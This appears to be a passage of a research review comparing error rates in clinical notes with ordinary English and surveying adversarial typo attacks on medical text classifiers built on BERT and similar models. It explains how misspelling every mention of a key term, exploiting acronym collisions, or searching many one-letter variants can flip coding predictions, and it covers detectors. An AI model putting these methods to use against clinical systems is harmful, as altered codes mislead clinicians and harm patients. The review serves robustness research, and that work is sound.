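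Errors can also be concentrated in medical terms, which an average rate does not show. *The Revival of the Notes Field* describes a count of misspellings in Italian endocrinology and rheumatology summaries, where medical jargon had the most frequent errors. "Prednisone", a steroid, had 12 misspellings for every 100 correct uses, while the everyday word "terapia" (therapy) had fewer than one. According to *Combining string and phonetic similarity matching to identify misspelt names of drugs*, up to one in six entries in electronic drug information systems has a misspelled generic name. A note with few errors overall may therefore still contain misspellings in the words that determine its code.

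### Dictated discharge summaries

Many doctors dictate their notes, and dictation produces different errors from typing. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) compared 217 notes from two US health systems with the original recordings. Speech recognition software produced a draft of each note, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The table shows errors per 100 words at each stage.

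| Stage | All 217 notes | 75 discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition draft | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Signed note | 0.3 | 0.4 |

These errors are mostly missing, added or wrong words. In one signed note, "groin mass" had become "grown mass". In one draft, the software had added a "no" that changed the finding from an obstructed bile duct to a clear one. A spell checker would not flag either error.

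The signed discharge summaries contained 163 errors in 42,873 words. Only 19 of these were in the category that covers misspellings, wrong prefixes, wrong suffixes and words missing from the software's dictionary, so there was at most one misspelling in about 2,250 words.

The summaries that Raja and Tuwani attacked were about 1,400 words long. At the rates Zhou and colleagues found, a signed summary of that length would contain about five errors, fewer than one of them a misspelling, so thirty planted typos would probably stand out. Dalianis cites a misspelling rate of 2.3 percent for Australian clinical text. At that rate, the same summary would already contain about 32 misspellings, and the attack would only double the number. Whether natural typos hide planted ones therefore depends on how a hospital produces its notes.

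MIMIC-III may differ from both, since its summaries are older and come from a hospital outside the dictation study. Fivez and colleagues collected misspellings from it, but their method doesn't measure the error rate per word.

More errors may remain at hospitals without transcriptionists, where doctors dictate straight into the record and correct the text themselves. Zhou and colleagues cite an Australian study in which emergency doctors' dictated notes contained 4.3 times as many errors as their typed ones. Zhou's group had earlier found 0.45 errors per 100 words in typed notes.

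### Standard English by comparison

Most of the rates for ordinary English come from Kukich's survey. The rates for newspapers (0.44 percent) and the web (0.8 percent) come from a study that Ehrentraut and colleagues cite. The table combines these with the clinical rates. Rates in the same column don't always measure the same thing, so the third column describes what was counted.

| Text | Errors per 100 words | What the count covers | Reported by |
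|---|---|---|---|
| **Clinical text** | | | |
| Dictated Oregon reports, 1995 | 0.02 to 0.05 | Misspellings that form no known word; calculated from published counts | Hersh and colleagues |
| Signed US discharge summaries, 2016 | 0.4 | Wrong, missing and added words; few misspellings | Zhou and colleagues |
| Typed US notes | 0.45 | Errors in typed notes, from the group's earlier study | Zhou and colleagues |
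| Canadian vaccine reports | 0.5 | Misspellings found by human readers after expansion of shorthand | Tolentino and colleagues |
| Swedish records, small sample | 1.1 | Misspelled words | Dalianis |
| Australian clinical text | 2.3 | Spelling errors | Dalianis |
| Swedish records, five units | 4.9 or 7.6 | Words missing from dictionaries, partly checked by hand | Uddin and Dalianis |
| French clinical text | about 10 | Spelling errors; accounts of the figure differ | Dalianis |
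| **Other English text** | | | |
| Associated Press news | 0.05 | Lower-case words that a spell checker rejected | Kukich |
| Scientific and scholarly text | 0.2 | Misspellings that form no known word | Kukich |
| Newspapers | 0.44 | Misspellings | Ehrentraut and colleagues |
| Web pages | 0.8 | Misspellings | Ehrentraut and colleagues |
| Handwritten essays by Cambridge applicants | 1.5 | All misspellings, including real words | Kukich |
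| Handwritten high school essays | 2.5 | All misspellings, including real words | Kukich |
| Typed telephone conversations by deaf users | 5 to 6 | Misspellings that form no known word | Kukich |

Kukich also gives error rates of 1 percent for expert typists and 3.2 percent for novices who copied magazine articles. The table omits them because she states the amount of text in characters, so the rates could be per word or per keystroke.

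The Oregon reports and the Associated Press news have about the same error rate. Their counts are the most comparable because both cover English text and mostly leave out errors that form another word. The typed American notes have an error rate similar to that of newspapers and lower than that of web pages. Web pages are probably the fairer comparison, because many ordinary classifiers are trained on unedited online reviews and posts. The Australian notes have about the same rate as high school essays. Only the largest Swedish count and the French one are clearly higher than those for most ordinary writing, and they have the problems already described.

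Clinical notes may compare less well with ordinary English today than these counts suggest, because most of the ordinary English rates date from before 1992. Kukich expected spell checkers to reduce errors in edited text, but Dalianis writes that patient record systems have no spell checkers because clinical vocabulary is so unusual. If that is generally true, errors may have become less common in ordinary English but not in clinical notes.

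*Automatically Detecting Failures in Natural Language Processing Tools for Online Community Text* cites earlier research in which patients misspelled medical terms significantly more often than clinicians did.

### Abbreviations and acronyms

An abbreviation is a shortened word or phrase, such as "pat" for "patient". An acronym is an abbreviation made from initial letters. The rates vary widely between hospitals and types of notes, but most are higher than those for the two kinds of ordinary text in this table.

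| Text | Abbreviations per 100 words |
|---|---|
| Hungarian eye clinic records | 20 |
| Swedish emergency records | 11 |
| Small collection of English clinical notes | 7.6 |
| Swedish radiology reports | 7.1 |
| Swedish nursing notes | 4.7 |
| Australian clinical text | 2.2 |
| Text messages | 5 |
| Posts on consumer health forums | 1 |

Dalianis compiled the studies behind the clinical rates. The Australian rate is the sum of that study's separate rates for abbreviations (0.7 percent) and acronyms (1.5 percent). For the English notes, Dalianis prints 0.8 percent, but the underlying counts of 1,386 abbreviations in 18,225 words give 7.6 percent. The text message rate comes from Ehrentraut and colleagues, who compared it with 10.6 percent for Swedish patient records. Zhou (2015) found a rate of 1 percent in health posts and gives 33.6 percent for medical records.

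Clinical notes therefore generally have much higher rates than other text, but the Australian and the Swedish nursing notes have lower rates than text messages. Acronyms made up 33 percent of the abbreviations in the Swedish emergency records and 55 percent in the radiology reports.

Many abbreviations have several meanings. Dalianis cites a 2001 study that found 33 percent of the abbreviations in English clinical text to be highly ambiguous. A later study of 40 abbreviations in Swedish dietetics notes found the same share. "RA" has more than 20 meanings in a large medical vocabulary, among them rheumatoid arthritis, renal artery, right atrium and refractory anemia. The correct code for a note containing "RA" therefore depends on the surrounding words, even when the writer made no mistake.

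The "non-standard" part of Raja and Tuwani's claim is harder to check, because these rates count standard and non-standard abbreviations together. Tolentino and colleagues mention many non-standard ones in their vaccine reports but don't give a proportion. Two of the acronyms that the attack misspelled, "cabg" and "ercp", are standard medical terms.

Abbreviations also differ from misspellings in how often they repeat. In one Swedish sample that Dalianis describes, a senior physician marked 2,050 abbreviations in 19,408 words of text, but only 335 were distinct, so each appeared about six times on average. Notes like these give a model many training examples of the local shorthand, but they may not contain a given misspelling more than once. A high rate of abbreviations is therefore weak evidence that the model will handle unfamiliar spellings badly, though a one-letter error in a short acronym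 can make it hard to identify.

### Time pressure and AI-drafted notes

Uddin and Dalianis, like Raja and Tuwani, blame hurried writing for the errors, but they did not measure how much time the writers had. The difference between emergency notes and pathology reports is also consistent with this explanation, since emergency departments are busy, but pathologists also write about different things and in a more regular format. Workman and colleagues suggest working conditions only as one possible reason. A better test would compare notes by the same clinicians on busy and quiet shifts.

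Zhou and colleagues found signs of hasty review. Transcriptionists mark unintelligible passages with blanks for the doctor to fill in, and 16 of the 217 signed notes still had them. In three notes, the missing word was clinically significant. Some of these doctors evidently did not read their notes closely, and the researchers wondered whether they had enough time. Notes waited a median of about 23 hours and a mean of more than four days for a signature, but doctors may still have been too busy to review them properly. The study did not measure workload.

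The notes in all these counts predate the AI scribes that US health systems now use widely. Language models rarely misspell words, so the notes they draft probably contain fewer typos than typed notes. But AI scribes work from recorded speech, so a draft with perfect spelling can still contain a misheard drug name or omit a "no".

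## How a small misspelling changes a classifier's output

The harm a misspelling does depends on what the classifier receives in place of the correct word. A word-based network usually receives the unknown token, and a word-piece model receives a few fragments. Medical vocabulary complicates this because many terms are either long and rare or very short. Some of these effects could make clinical notes more exposed than standard English, others are the same in any text, and a few would make clinical notes safer.

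### The unknown token

In a max-pooling network like the one Raja and Tuwani attacked, a single word can decide whether a code appears. A filter's response to a phrase is the sum of one score for each word, and Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) show in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* that one word often supplies most of the total. In their network for reviews of electronic products, one filter's response to "poorly designed junk" was 7.31, and "poorly" accounted for 5.47 of it. Max pooling then keeps only the filter's highest response.

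A toy network with one filter and one code, for mechanical ventilation, illustrates the effect of a typo. All its numbers are hypothetical. The filter covers two words at a time and responds to these pairs:

| Word pair | First word | Second word | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| tracheostomy tube | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| tracheostomy procedure | 4.0 | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| chest tube | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| (unknown) tube | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
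| (unknown) procedure | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If v is the highest response in the note, the probability of the ventilation code is

ŷ = σ(1.5v − 4.5).

Suppose every note mentions a chest tube and all other pairs have responses below 1.8. The misspelling "tacheostomy" is not in the vocabulary, so it becomes the unknown token.

| Mentions of "tracheostomy" | Pair with the highest response | v | Probability of the code |
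|---|---|---|---|
| One, correct | tracheostomy tube | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| One, misspelled | chest tube | 1.8 | 0.14 |
| Two, both correct | tracheostomy tube | 5.0 | 0.95 |
| Two, first one misspelled | tracheostomy procedure | 4.6 | 0.92 |
| Two, both misspelled | chest tube | 1.8 | 0.14 |

In a note with a single mention, one missing letter lowers the code's predicted probability from nearly 1 to well below the usual threshold of 0.5. "Chest tube" then gives the highest response only because the misspelled term no longer does. Jacovi and colleagues call such responses "accidental" and found that they carry little information. When they discarded about 44 percent of the pooled values in a network that classifies film reviews, its accuracy rose slightly.

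A second, correctly spelled mention almost completely prevents the drop. An attacker therefore needs one edit for each mention, and the attack on discharge summaries followed this pattern. It misspelled both mentions of "tracheostomy" that Raja and Tuwani print. In the heart bypass patient's summary, it changed "hyperlipidemia" to "hyperlipiddemia" in one list and to "hyperlipdiemia" in the medical history, and the code for that condition dropped out of the top five.

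Repeating a term protects against random errors much better than against deliberate ones. If thirty errors fall at random in a 1,400-word summary, they have a 2.1 percent chance of hitting a term that appears once, but only about a 0.05 percent chance of hitting both mentions of a term that appears twice. An attacker who knows which word matters can misspell both mentions with two edits. Repetition may partly explain why random typos did so little damage to the discharge-summary classifier.

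The toy example exaggerates the effect of losing one filter, since a real network combines hundreds. But several filters may depend on the same word, in which case one typo weakens them all. The mechanism is certain because it follows from the network's equations, but researchers would have to measure how many codes depend on a single mention of one word.

The unknown token works the same way in hospital notes and film reviews. A one-sentence review may contain its decisive word only once, whereas a discharge summary often names a diagnosis in several places, so it should be harder to attack with the same number of edits. But a code that depends on a single mention lacks this protection, even in a long note.

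### Word pieces

BERT, a widely used transformer from Google, has a vocabulary of word pieces. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) explains that BERT's tokenizer takes the longest piece that matches the beginning of a word, then does the same with the remaining letters. It splits "natuee", a typo for "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e".

Different tokenizers split the same typo into different fragments. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers, which were taken from well-known models. The table shows how five of these tokenizers split "doctro", a typo of "doctor". The last column gives the share of its accuracy that each model lost when simple English questions contained typos.

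| Source of tokenizer | "doctor" | "doctro" | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 | doctor | do, ct, ro | 8% |
| mBERT | doctor | doc, tro | 11% |
| ByT5 | d, o, c, t, o, r | d, o, c, t, r, o | 17% |
| GPT-2 | doctor | doct, ro | 18% |
| GPT-4o | doctor | doct, ro | 24% |

The number of pieces a tokenizer splits a misspelled word into doesn't predict how much accuracy the model loses. Of the four tokenizers that keep "doctor" whole, Llama's split "doctro" into the most pieces, but the model that used it lost the least accuracy. These losses are rough estimates because the English set has only 40 basic questions in various misspelled versions.

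Fragments cause problems when they were rare in the model's training data. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "asssembly", which a tokenizer may split into "ass" and "sembly". The model has learned very little about "sembly" because it is so rare. Even common fragments can be misleading in a new combination, since "doc" and "ro" also occur in many unrelated words.

Correctly spelled medical terms often get split into fragments too. In *CharacterBERT*, El Boukkouri, Ferret and colleagues (2020) built a medical vocabulary from MIMIC-III notes and biomedical abstracts and compared it with BERT's general vocabulary.

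| Term | Medical vocabulary | General vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| paracetamol | paracetamol | para, ce, tam, ol |
| choledocholithiasis (bile duct stones) | choledoch, olithiasis | cho, led, och, oli, thi, asi, s |
| borborygmi (stomach rumbling) | bor, bor, yg, mi | bo, rb, ory, gm, i |

In a sample of a million words of medical text, about 13 percent were stored whole in the medical vocabulary but had to be split into pieces with the general one.

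A model can learn to recognize an odd split if it always sees the same one. BERT divides "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", which breaks up the medical ending "-itis", but *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) notes that such a split isn't necessarily bad. *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023) supports this with "abdominopelvic". The tokenizer split the word into "abdom", "ino", "pe", "lv" and "ic", but the model still placed it close to related words such as "sacropelvic" and "uteropelvic".

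Some models also cope with unfamiliar splits of correct text. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct scored only about 3 percent lower on two tests when Chinese text was split into single characters instead of the model's usual tokens. Splitting alone therefore can't explain the harm from a typo. A typo also changes the letters, so the model has to connect an unfamiliar sequence of tokens with a word it learned under another spelling.

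It is unclear whether this mechanism makes clinical text more or less vulnerable than standard English. A general vocabulary already splits "choledocholithiasis" into seven pieces, and a typo near the end of the word would usually leave the first few intact. A common English word such as "doctor" is a single token, so any typo replaces that token. Altıntaş and colleagues found that tokenizers with more whole-word tokens tended to be more vulnerable to noise. A medical vocabulary that keeps "paracetamol" whole might therefore help a model process the word when it is spelled correctly but make the model more vulnerable to misspellings of it. This is plausible, but they didn't test medical models, and the English results in the table show no clear pattern.

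One direct comparison suggests that medical text is no more exposed to misspellings than other text. *Evaluating Tokenizers Impact on OOVs Representation with Transformers Models* (Benamar, Grouin and colleagues, 2022) tested how two French versions of BERT represent misspelled words. According to *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, the study took 100 natural misspellings from each of three collections and measured the cosine similarity between the tokens of the misspelled and correct forms. On a scale where identical representations score 100 percent, the average was 39 percent for medical text, 27 percent for emails and 19 percent for legal text.

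All three averages are low, so typos changed the representations a great deal in every collection, but they changed the medical words least. The test used only 100 words per collection and did not measure whether a classifier made more errors. Benamar and colleagues also found that the effect of a minor misspelling cannot be predicted, because similar misspellings change a word's representation in different ways.

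### Long, rare keywords

In both standard English and clinical notes, a classifier that relies on a few words is vulnerable to anyone who can find them. When Sun and colleagues put one typo in the word with the largest gradient, BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 92.9 to 69.0 percent. A typo in a random word lowered it only to 86.1 percent, and one in the word with the smallest gradient to 91.7 percent.

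Clinical keywords may still be easier to remove because they have fewer substitutes. A network can learn to recognize a favorable film review from "beautiful", "triumph" and many other words of praise, but a clinical note has few ways to name a tracheostomy. If the writer uses the full term throughout, misspelling it every time removes the most direct evidence for the procedure, though the note may also describe the ventilator, the surgery and the care of the tube. It is plausible that clinical codes depend on fewer interchangeable words, but these experiments don't test it.

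Long words offer an attacker many possible typos. "Tracheostomy" has 12 letters, which gives the following one-edit typos:

| Operation | How to count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | one for each letter | 12 |
| Swap | one for each neighboring pair | 11 |
| Insert | 26 letters in 13 positions | 338 |
| Replace | neighboring letter keys on a standard keyboard | about 50 |

Twelve of the insertions are duplicates, because doubling a letter gives the same result whether the extra letter goes before or after the original. That leaves about 400 different misspellings.

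How much this choice helps the attacker depends on the model's input. A word-based network turns almost all 400 misspellings into the same unknown token, but a word-piece or character model receives a different input for nearly every one, so the attacker can try them all and keep the most harmful. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) measured the effect on one-sentence film reviews by trying every permitted one-character edit until one reversed the model's classification.

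| Model input | Accuracy on clean text | After one chosen edit | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 26% |
| Words and characters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 30% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 49% |
| Characters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 54% |

The character model received every letter of each misspelled word, yet it lost twice as large a share of its accuracy as the word model. BERT also differs from the other three models in its architecture and training, so its result is weaker evidence about tokenization.

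The results for individual operations support this explanation. Adding a letter, which allows the most variants, lowered BERT's accuracy to 46.2 percent, while swapping letters lowered it only to 64.1 percent. The word-based model's results were much closer, at 60.0 and 64.3 percent.

Pruthi and colleagues define a classifier's sensitivity as the average of u/n over many sentences, where n is the number of different edits an attacker can make to a sentence and u is the number of different inputs the classifier receives as a result. For the typos of "tracheostomy" alone, sensitivity would be close to 1/400 in a word-based network, which replaces them with a single unknown token, and close to 1 in a character model. Low sensitivity gives the attacker fewer inputs to choose from, but it doesn't protect the classifier if the unknown token is enough to make it drop the code.

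A medical coding model that splits words into pieces, such as PLM-ICD, might handle random typos better than a word-based network but give an attacker more ways to change its output. The film-review results make this plausible, though Pruthi and colleagues did not test long documents or medical terms.

Longer words are also more likely to contain accidental typos. If a typist makes one error per 1,000 letters, a 12-letter word has a 1.2 percent chance of containing one, compared with 0.3 percent for a three-letter word. If the important words in clinical notes are longer than those in ordinary English, we should expect typos in them more often, but this is no reason to expect each typo to do more harm.

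### Short acronyms

One wrong letter can turn the acronym for one diagnosis into the acronym for another. R is next to T on a standard keyboard, so a slip can change "uti" (urinary tract infection) to "uri" (upper respiratory infection). Both abbreviations are common, and a classifier with both in its vocabulary loses evidence for the first condition and gains false evidence for the second. This may be worse than a typo that produces an unknown token.

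Changing one letter is more likely to produce another term in use when the original is short, because there are fewer possible short strings. There are 17,576 three-letter combinations. If a hospital used 1,000 of them as abbreviations, spread evenly, then on average about four of the 75 strings that differ from a given abbreviation by one letter would also be in use. There are so many possible 12-letter strings that changing one letter in a 12-letter word very rarely produces another word.

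A typo that forms another known word can mislead a model even when the context makes the meaning obvious. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, and 6 of their 14 models no longer gave the right answer. The tokenizers had separate tokens for "week" and "weak", so the errors were not caused by the typo being split into fragments.

If a typo in an acronym doesn't form another acronym, few correct letters are left to identify the original. "Tacheostomy" keeps 11 of the 12 letters of "tracheostomy" in order, but one wrong letter in "uti" changes a third of the acronym. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Encodings* that the typo "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", so the letters alone don't show which word the writer meant.

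Word pieces may offer little help, because general vocabularies lack many clinical abbreviations. In an example from *CancerBERT* (2021), BERT splits "HER2", a gene important in breast cancer, into "HER" and "2", and neither piece is close in meaning to the full name.

The remaining clue to the original word is its context. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, tested how well context distinguishes English words that look the same when their middle letters are scrambled, such as "form" and "from". They hid one of these words in each of about 2.6 million sentences. Among the possible originals, BERT gave the correct word the highest probability 96.58 percent of the time.

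Context worked less well for some pairs of words. BERT chose correctly in 99.7 percent of cases where the answer was "form" and the alternative was "from", but in only 39.1 percent where the answer was "spectre" and the alternative was "sceptre". One likely reason is that "form" and "from" usually have different grammatical roles, whereas "spectre" and "sceptre" are both nouns. Acronyms for diagnoses, such as "uti" and "uri", resemble the harder pair because they can appear in the same place in a list. The other words in the test sentences were spelled correctly, which would not be true of a note under attack.

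Large language models may depend on spelling even more than this experiment suggests. Sperduti and Moreo cite evidence that these models rely more on a scrambled word's form than on its context. If so, the models should recover a misspelled "tracheostomy" more easily than a misspelled "uti".

Acronyms are the strongest reason to expect an edit to do more harm in clinical text, because most clinical notes contain many more abbreviations than ordinary writing. The evidence for this is still limited to reasoning and tests with ordinary words. Pruthi and colleagues did not let their attacker edit words with fewer than four letters, which excludes many acronyms, so we can't tell from their results how vulnerable acronyms are.

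Unmodified abbreviations can also be difficult for a model trained on other kinds of text. In the *TokSuite* experiments, abbreviations in the English questions lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percent, compared with 15 percent for typos. But those models were trained on general web text, and a classifier trained on hospital notes encounters "cabg" often enough to treat it as an ordinary word.

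### How natural errors could make an attack easier

Even if each edit does the same harm in any text, errors already in a note might help an attacker by reducing the number of further edits needed to change the output. In the toy network, a natural typo in one of two mentions of "tracheostomy" lowers the code's probability only from 0.95 to 0.92, but the attacker then has to misspell one mention instead of two. A classifier could therefore score well on notes with natural typos and still fail after fewer malicious edits than on clean notes.

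This would happen rarely in most of the notes for which researchers have counted errors. If misspellings affect 2.3 percent of words, the rate for the Australian notes, the chance that at least one of two mentions is misspelled is

1 − (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percent. In the dictated American summaries, with at most one misspelling in about 2,250 words, it would be below 0.1 percent. For a word as hard to spell as "prednisone" in the Italian notes, with 12 misspellings for every 100 correct uses, it rises to about 20 percent. These estimates assume that errors are independent, but a writer who doesn't know how to spell a term may get it wrong every time.

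Natural misspellings can reduce the number of edits an attacker needs against any classifier that relies on repeated keywords, because some mentions of a keyword may already be misspelled. It is unknown whether this happens often enough in real clinical notes to matter. Natural misspellings would have the same effect in unedited online reviews, where a short text may mention a keyword only once.

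Natural errors might also hide malicious ones from a reader or a detection program. Raja and Tuwani suspected that a program trained to recognize attacked documents would have difficulty because so few words change. That difficulty would exist in clean text as well. Even where natural typos do hide an attack, they affect only the chance of catching it, not the classifier's score.

### How natural errors could make a model more tolerant

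Models can learn to read misspelled text if their training data contains it. El Boukkouri and colleagues showed this on MedNLI, a set of clinical sentence pairs used to test whether a model can tell if one sentence supports or contradicts the other. They misspelled up to 40 percent of the words at random. BERT and a character-based version of it lost less accuracy when the training sentences also contained such errors than when only the test sentences did. This is the best evidence that noisy clinical notes could make a model more robust, though real notes have far fewer errors than the most heavily misspelled sentences in the experiment.

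Sperduti and Moreo trained small versions of BERT entirely on scrambled text. They put the middle letters of every Wikipedia word with at least four letters into alphabetical order, so that "people" became "pelope" and "should" became "shloud". They tested the models on GLUE, a standard set of English tasks. After 500,000 training steps, the model trained on scrambled text scored an average of 0.675, compared with 0.712 for one trained on normal text. After two million steps, the scrambled-text model reached 0.709.

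This success depended on consistent scrambling. "People" always became "pelope", and the tokenizer, built from the scrambled text, had a single token for it, so the model treated it as an ordinary word. Sperduti and Moreo point out that when "person" is one token, a scrambled version is a new item rather than a damaged copy of a familiar word. Their result therefore shows that a model can learn a frequent misspelling from its contexts, but not that it can interpret one it has never seen.

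Raja and Tuwani doubted word pieces because they assumed a vocabulary from a standard dictionary, but developers can also build one from noisy text. Altıntaş and colleagues note that a tokenizer trained on web pages full of "teh" is more likely to keep it as a single token. One trained on hospital notes could do the same with a common misspelling of "presents". But a misspelling that occurs only once in the training data will not get its own token, and the model will have little chance to learn what it means. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes the burden of connecting each variant's token sequence with the same word.

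Typos in the training notes could also help by making the network less dependent on any one keyword. If "tracheostomy" becomes the unknown token in some notes that have the ventilation code, the network has to predict the code from other words, such as "ventilator". But this would require enough misspelled examples to affect training, and most notes have low error rates, so a large effect is unlikely.

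Training on random typos doesn't necessarily protect a model against chosen ones. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews and an equal number of copies, each with one random typo. One chosen edit of any type then reduced its accuracy to 41.0 percent, compared with 45.8 percent before the extra training. The training helped slightly against swaps, raising accuracy under attack from 64.1 to 68.3 percent, but made the model more vulnerable to added letters. They observed that the training did not prepare the model for attacks on new words. A classifier trained on hospital notes could learn the most common misspellings of "tracheostomy", but an attacker would still have hundreds of others to try.

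## Attacks on other medical text, and who could carry one out

The closest forerunner to Raja and Tuwani's study appeared ten months before it, although they believed that nobody had previously tested adversarial examples on clinical text. In *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) attacked models that infer diagnoses from MIMIC-III notes, a task that also allows many correct labels per document. Their program, Clinical-Attacker, can work with or without access to a model's internals. They report that it easily changed the models' predictions while the notes kept their medical meaning. Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) also wrote that no one had yet tested clinical language software in this way, in *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*, which appeared two months after Raja and Tuwani's study.

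### Typos in the words that matter

*On Adversarial Examples for Biomedical NLP Tasks*, from April 2020, covers two tasks. In entity recognition, a model marks the names of chemicals or diseases in a text, here 1,500 articles from the research database PubMed. In sentence similarity, it scores how close two biomedical sentences are in meaning. Araujo and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, one pretrained on PubMed abstracts and one on the abstracts plus MIMIC-III notes. They put a random typo into every word that a program had identified as a medical term. The typo either swapped two neighboring letters, as in "warafrin" for "warfarin", or replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, as in "warfsrin".

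| Task and measure | Pretraining | Clean | Swapped letters | Neighboring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, F1 | Abstracts | 0.901 | 0.583 | 0.708 |
| Chemicals, F1 | Abstracts and notes | 0.894 | 0.728 | 0.578 |
| Diseases, F1 | Abstracts | 0.838 | 0.441 | 0.368 |
| Diseases, F1 | Abstracts and notes | 0.828 | 0.467 | 0.360 |
| Similarity, correlation with human scores | Abstracts | 0.829 | 0.765 | 0.759 |
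| Similarity, correlation with human scores | Abstracts and notes | 0.832 | 0.622 | 0.656 |

Random typos did little to the discharge-summary classifier because most of them fell on words it hardly used. Here every typo fell on a medical term, and disease recognition scores dropped by about half or more, even though the letter changes weren't tailored to the model. Entity recognition is also an unusually hard test because the model has to label the misspelled word itself, while a document classifier can use the rest of the note.

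If pretraining on noisy hospital notes made a model more robust to typos, the version pretrained on MIMIC-III should have held up better, but it did so in only two of the six comparisons, both with swapped letters. The chemical scores also look odd, because swapped letters did less harm to one version and neighboring-key typos did less harm to the other. Two rows of the published table may have changed places, in which case the two versions were about equally robust on chemicals. Either way, pretraining on MIMIC-III gave no clear protection. Araujo and colleagues describe misspellings as possible but unusual in medical resources, contrary to the premise that medical writing is full of errors.

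They also tried adversarial training, which adds misspelled copies of the training texts. For the version pretrained on notes, this raised the disease recognition score under neighboring-key typos from 0.360 to 0.704 and left the clean score at 0.835. They concluded that the method did not significantly reduce performance on clean text, but in their similarity results, training on swapped letters lowered the same version's correlation on clean sentences from 0.832 to 0.615.

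Replacing whole words can do even more damage. When Araujo and colleagues replaced disease names with synonyms, the F1 score for diseases fell to about 0.35. *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) replaced each name that BERT had recognized with another of the same type, such as one disease with another, looking for a replacement that BERT would miss. This succeeded for more than 99 percent of names in two biomedical collections. On ordinary English, it succeeded for 97.5 percent in one standard collection and about 89 percent in another, which consists of online discussions. BERT was therefore somewhat easier to fool on biomedical text, though the test involved no misspellings. Versions of BERT pretrained on biomedical or scientific papers were fooled just as often.

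### An attack that needs only the model's scores

*BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) attacks classifiers that decide whether a sentence reports a harmful effect of a drug. It is a black-box attack in which the attacker can read the probability of each answer. The program deletes each word in turn, ranks the words by how far the probability of the correct answer falls, and works down the list. For each word, it tries synonyms first. If none changes the answer, it tries misspellings, such as "clpazoine" for the drug clozapine, and finally it writes out numbers as words.

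The table shows each model's accuracy on sentences from medical case reports and on tweets, before and after the attack. BioBERT, SciBERT and ClinicalBERT are versions of BERT pretrained on biomedical papers, scientific papers and hospital notes, respectively. RoBERTa is a version pretrained for longer on general text, and HAN is an older kind of neural network.

| Model | Case reports, before | After | Tweets, before | After |
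|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| BERT | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| SciBERT | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.57 |

ClinicalBERT lost about as much accuracy as ordinary BERT, so pretraining on hospital notes seems to have made little difference to its robustness. Every model except HAN lost more accuracy on tweets than on case reports. This is consistent with informal writing making models more vulnerable, but the two collections also differ in subject matter and sentence length, and many of the successful changes were synonyms rather than character edits.

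When Mondal tested the methods separately on two of the models, misspellings lowered accuracy by an average of 38 percent and synonyms by 35 percent. Misspellings were therefore about as harmful as synonyms, but two biomedical experts found the misspelled sentences less natural. The experts still gave the right answer for 90 percent of the attacked case-report sentences and 94 percent of the tweets, which is better evidence that the meaning survived than we have for the discharge-summary attack. However, their scores are for the full attack, in which the program changed between 5 and 23 percent of the words on average, while thirty edits to a discharge summary change only about 2 percent.

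### Whether a spelling check can find the typos

Wang, Park and colleagues attacked longer documents, MIMIC-III discharge summaries, which they used with ClinicalBERT to predict whether a patient would return to the hospital within 30 days. They tried two attacks, DeepWordBug and Text-FGM. DeepWordBug finds the important words without using gradients and swaps, substitutes or deletes letters in them. Text-FGM uses gradients to replace words with other real words. Each attack could change up to 4, 8 or 16 percent of a summary's words.

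With an 8 percent limit, Text-FGM succeeded on almost 80 percent of the summaries. Wang and colleagues also report that it lowered accuracy from 0.672 to 0.450, but if 80 percent of the correct predictions had changed, accuracy would have fallen to about 0.13. They may have measured the lower accuracy on a mixture of clean and attacked summaries. DeepWordBug's success rate was also high and rose with the number of changed words.

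Wang and colleagues found that a spell checker rejected clearly more words in summaries attacked with DeepWordBug than in clean ones. They had expected a spelling check to work poorly on clinical notes, where an attacker's typos would be mixed with many natural errors and abbreviations. *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification* makes the same argument. Counting rejected words was of little use against Text-FGM, which produces correctly spelled words.

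They then built a second detector, MATCH, which compares the summary with the patient's vital signs and laboratory results over the last 120 hours of the stay and flags the summary if the two lead to different conclusions. On its own, at the 16 percent limit, MATCH caught just over 60 percent of the DeepWordBug summaries and wrongly flagged 30 percent of the clean ones. With the spelling count as a first filter, the two together caught nearly all the attacked summaries with almost no false alarms, so most of this performance seems to come from the spelling count.

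This is evidence against the idea that natural errors hide malicious ones, at least for heavy attacks. In a 1,400-word summary, even the lowest limit allows 56 misspelled words, nearly twice the most that Raja and Tuwani allowed. Ten typos would be harder to tell from the natural variation between notes, but none of these studies tested so few.

### Misspelled and added words in cancer reports

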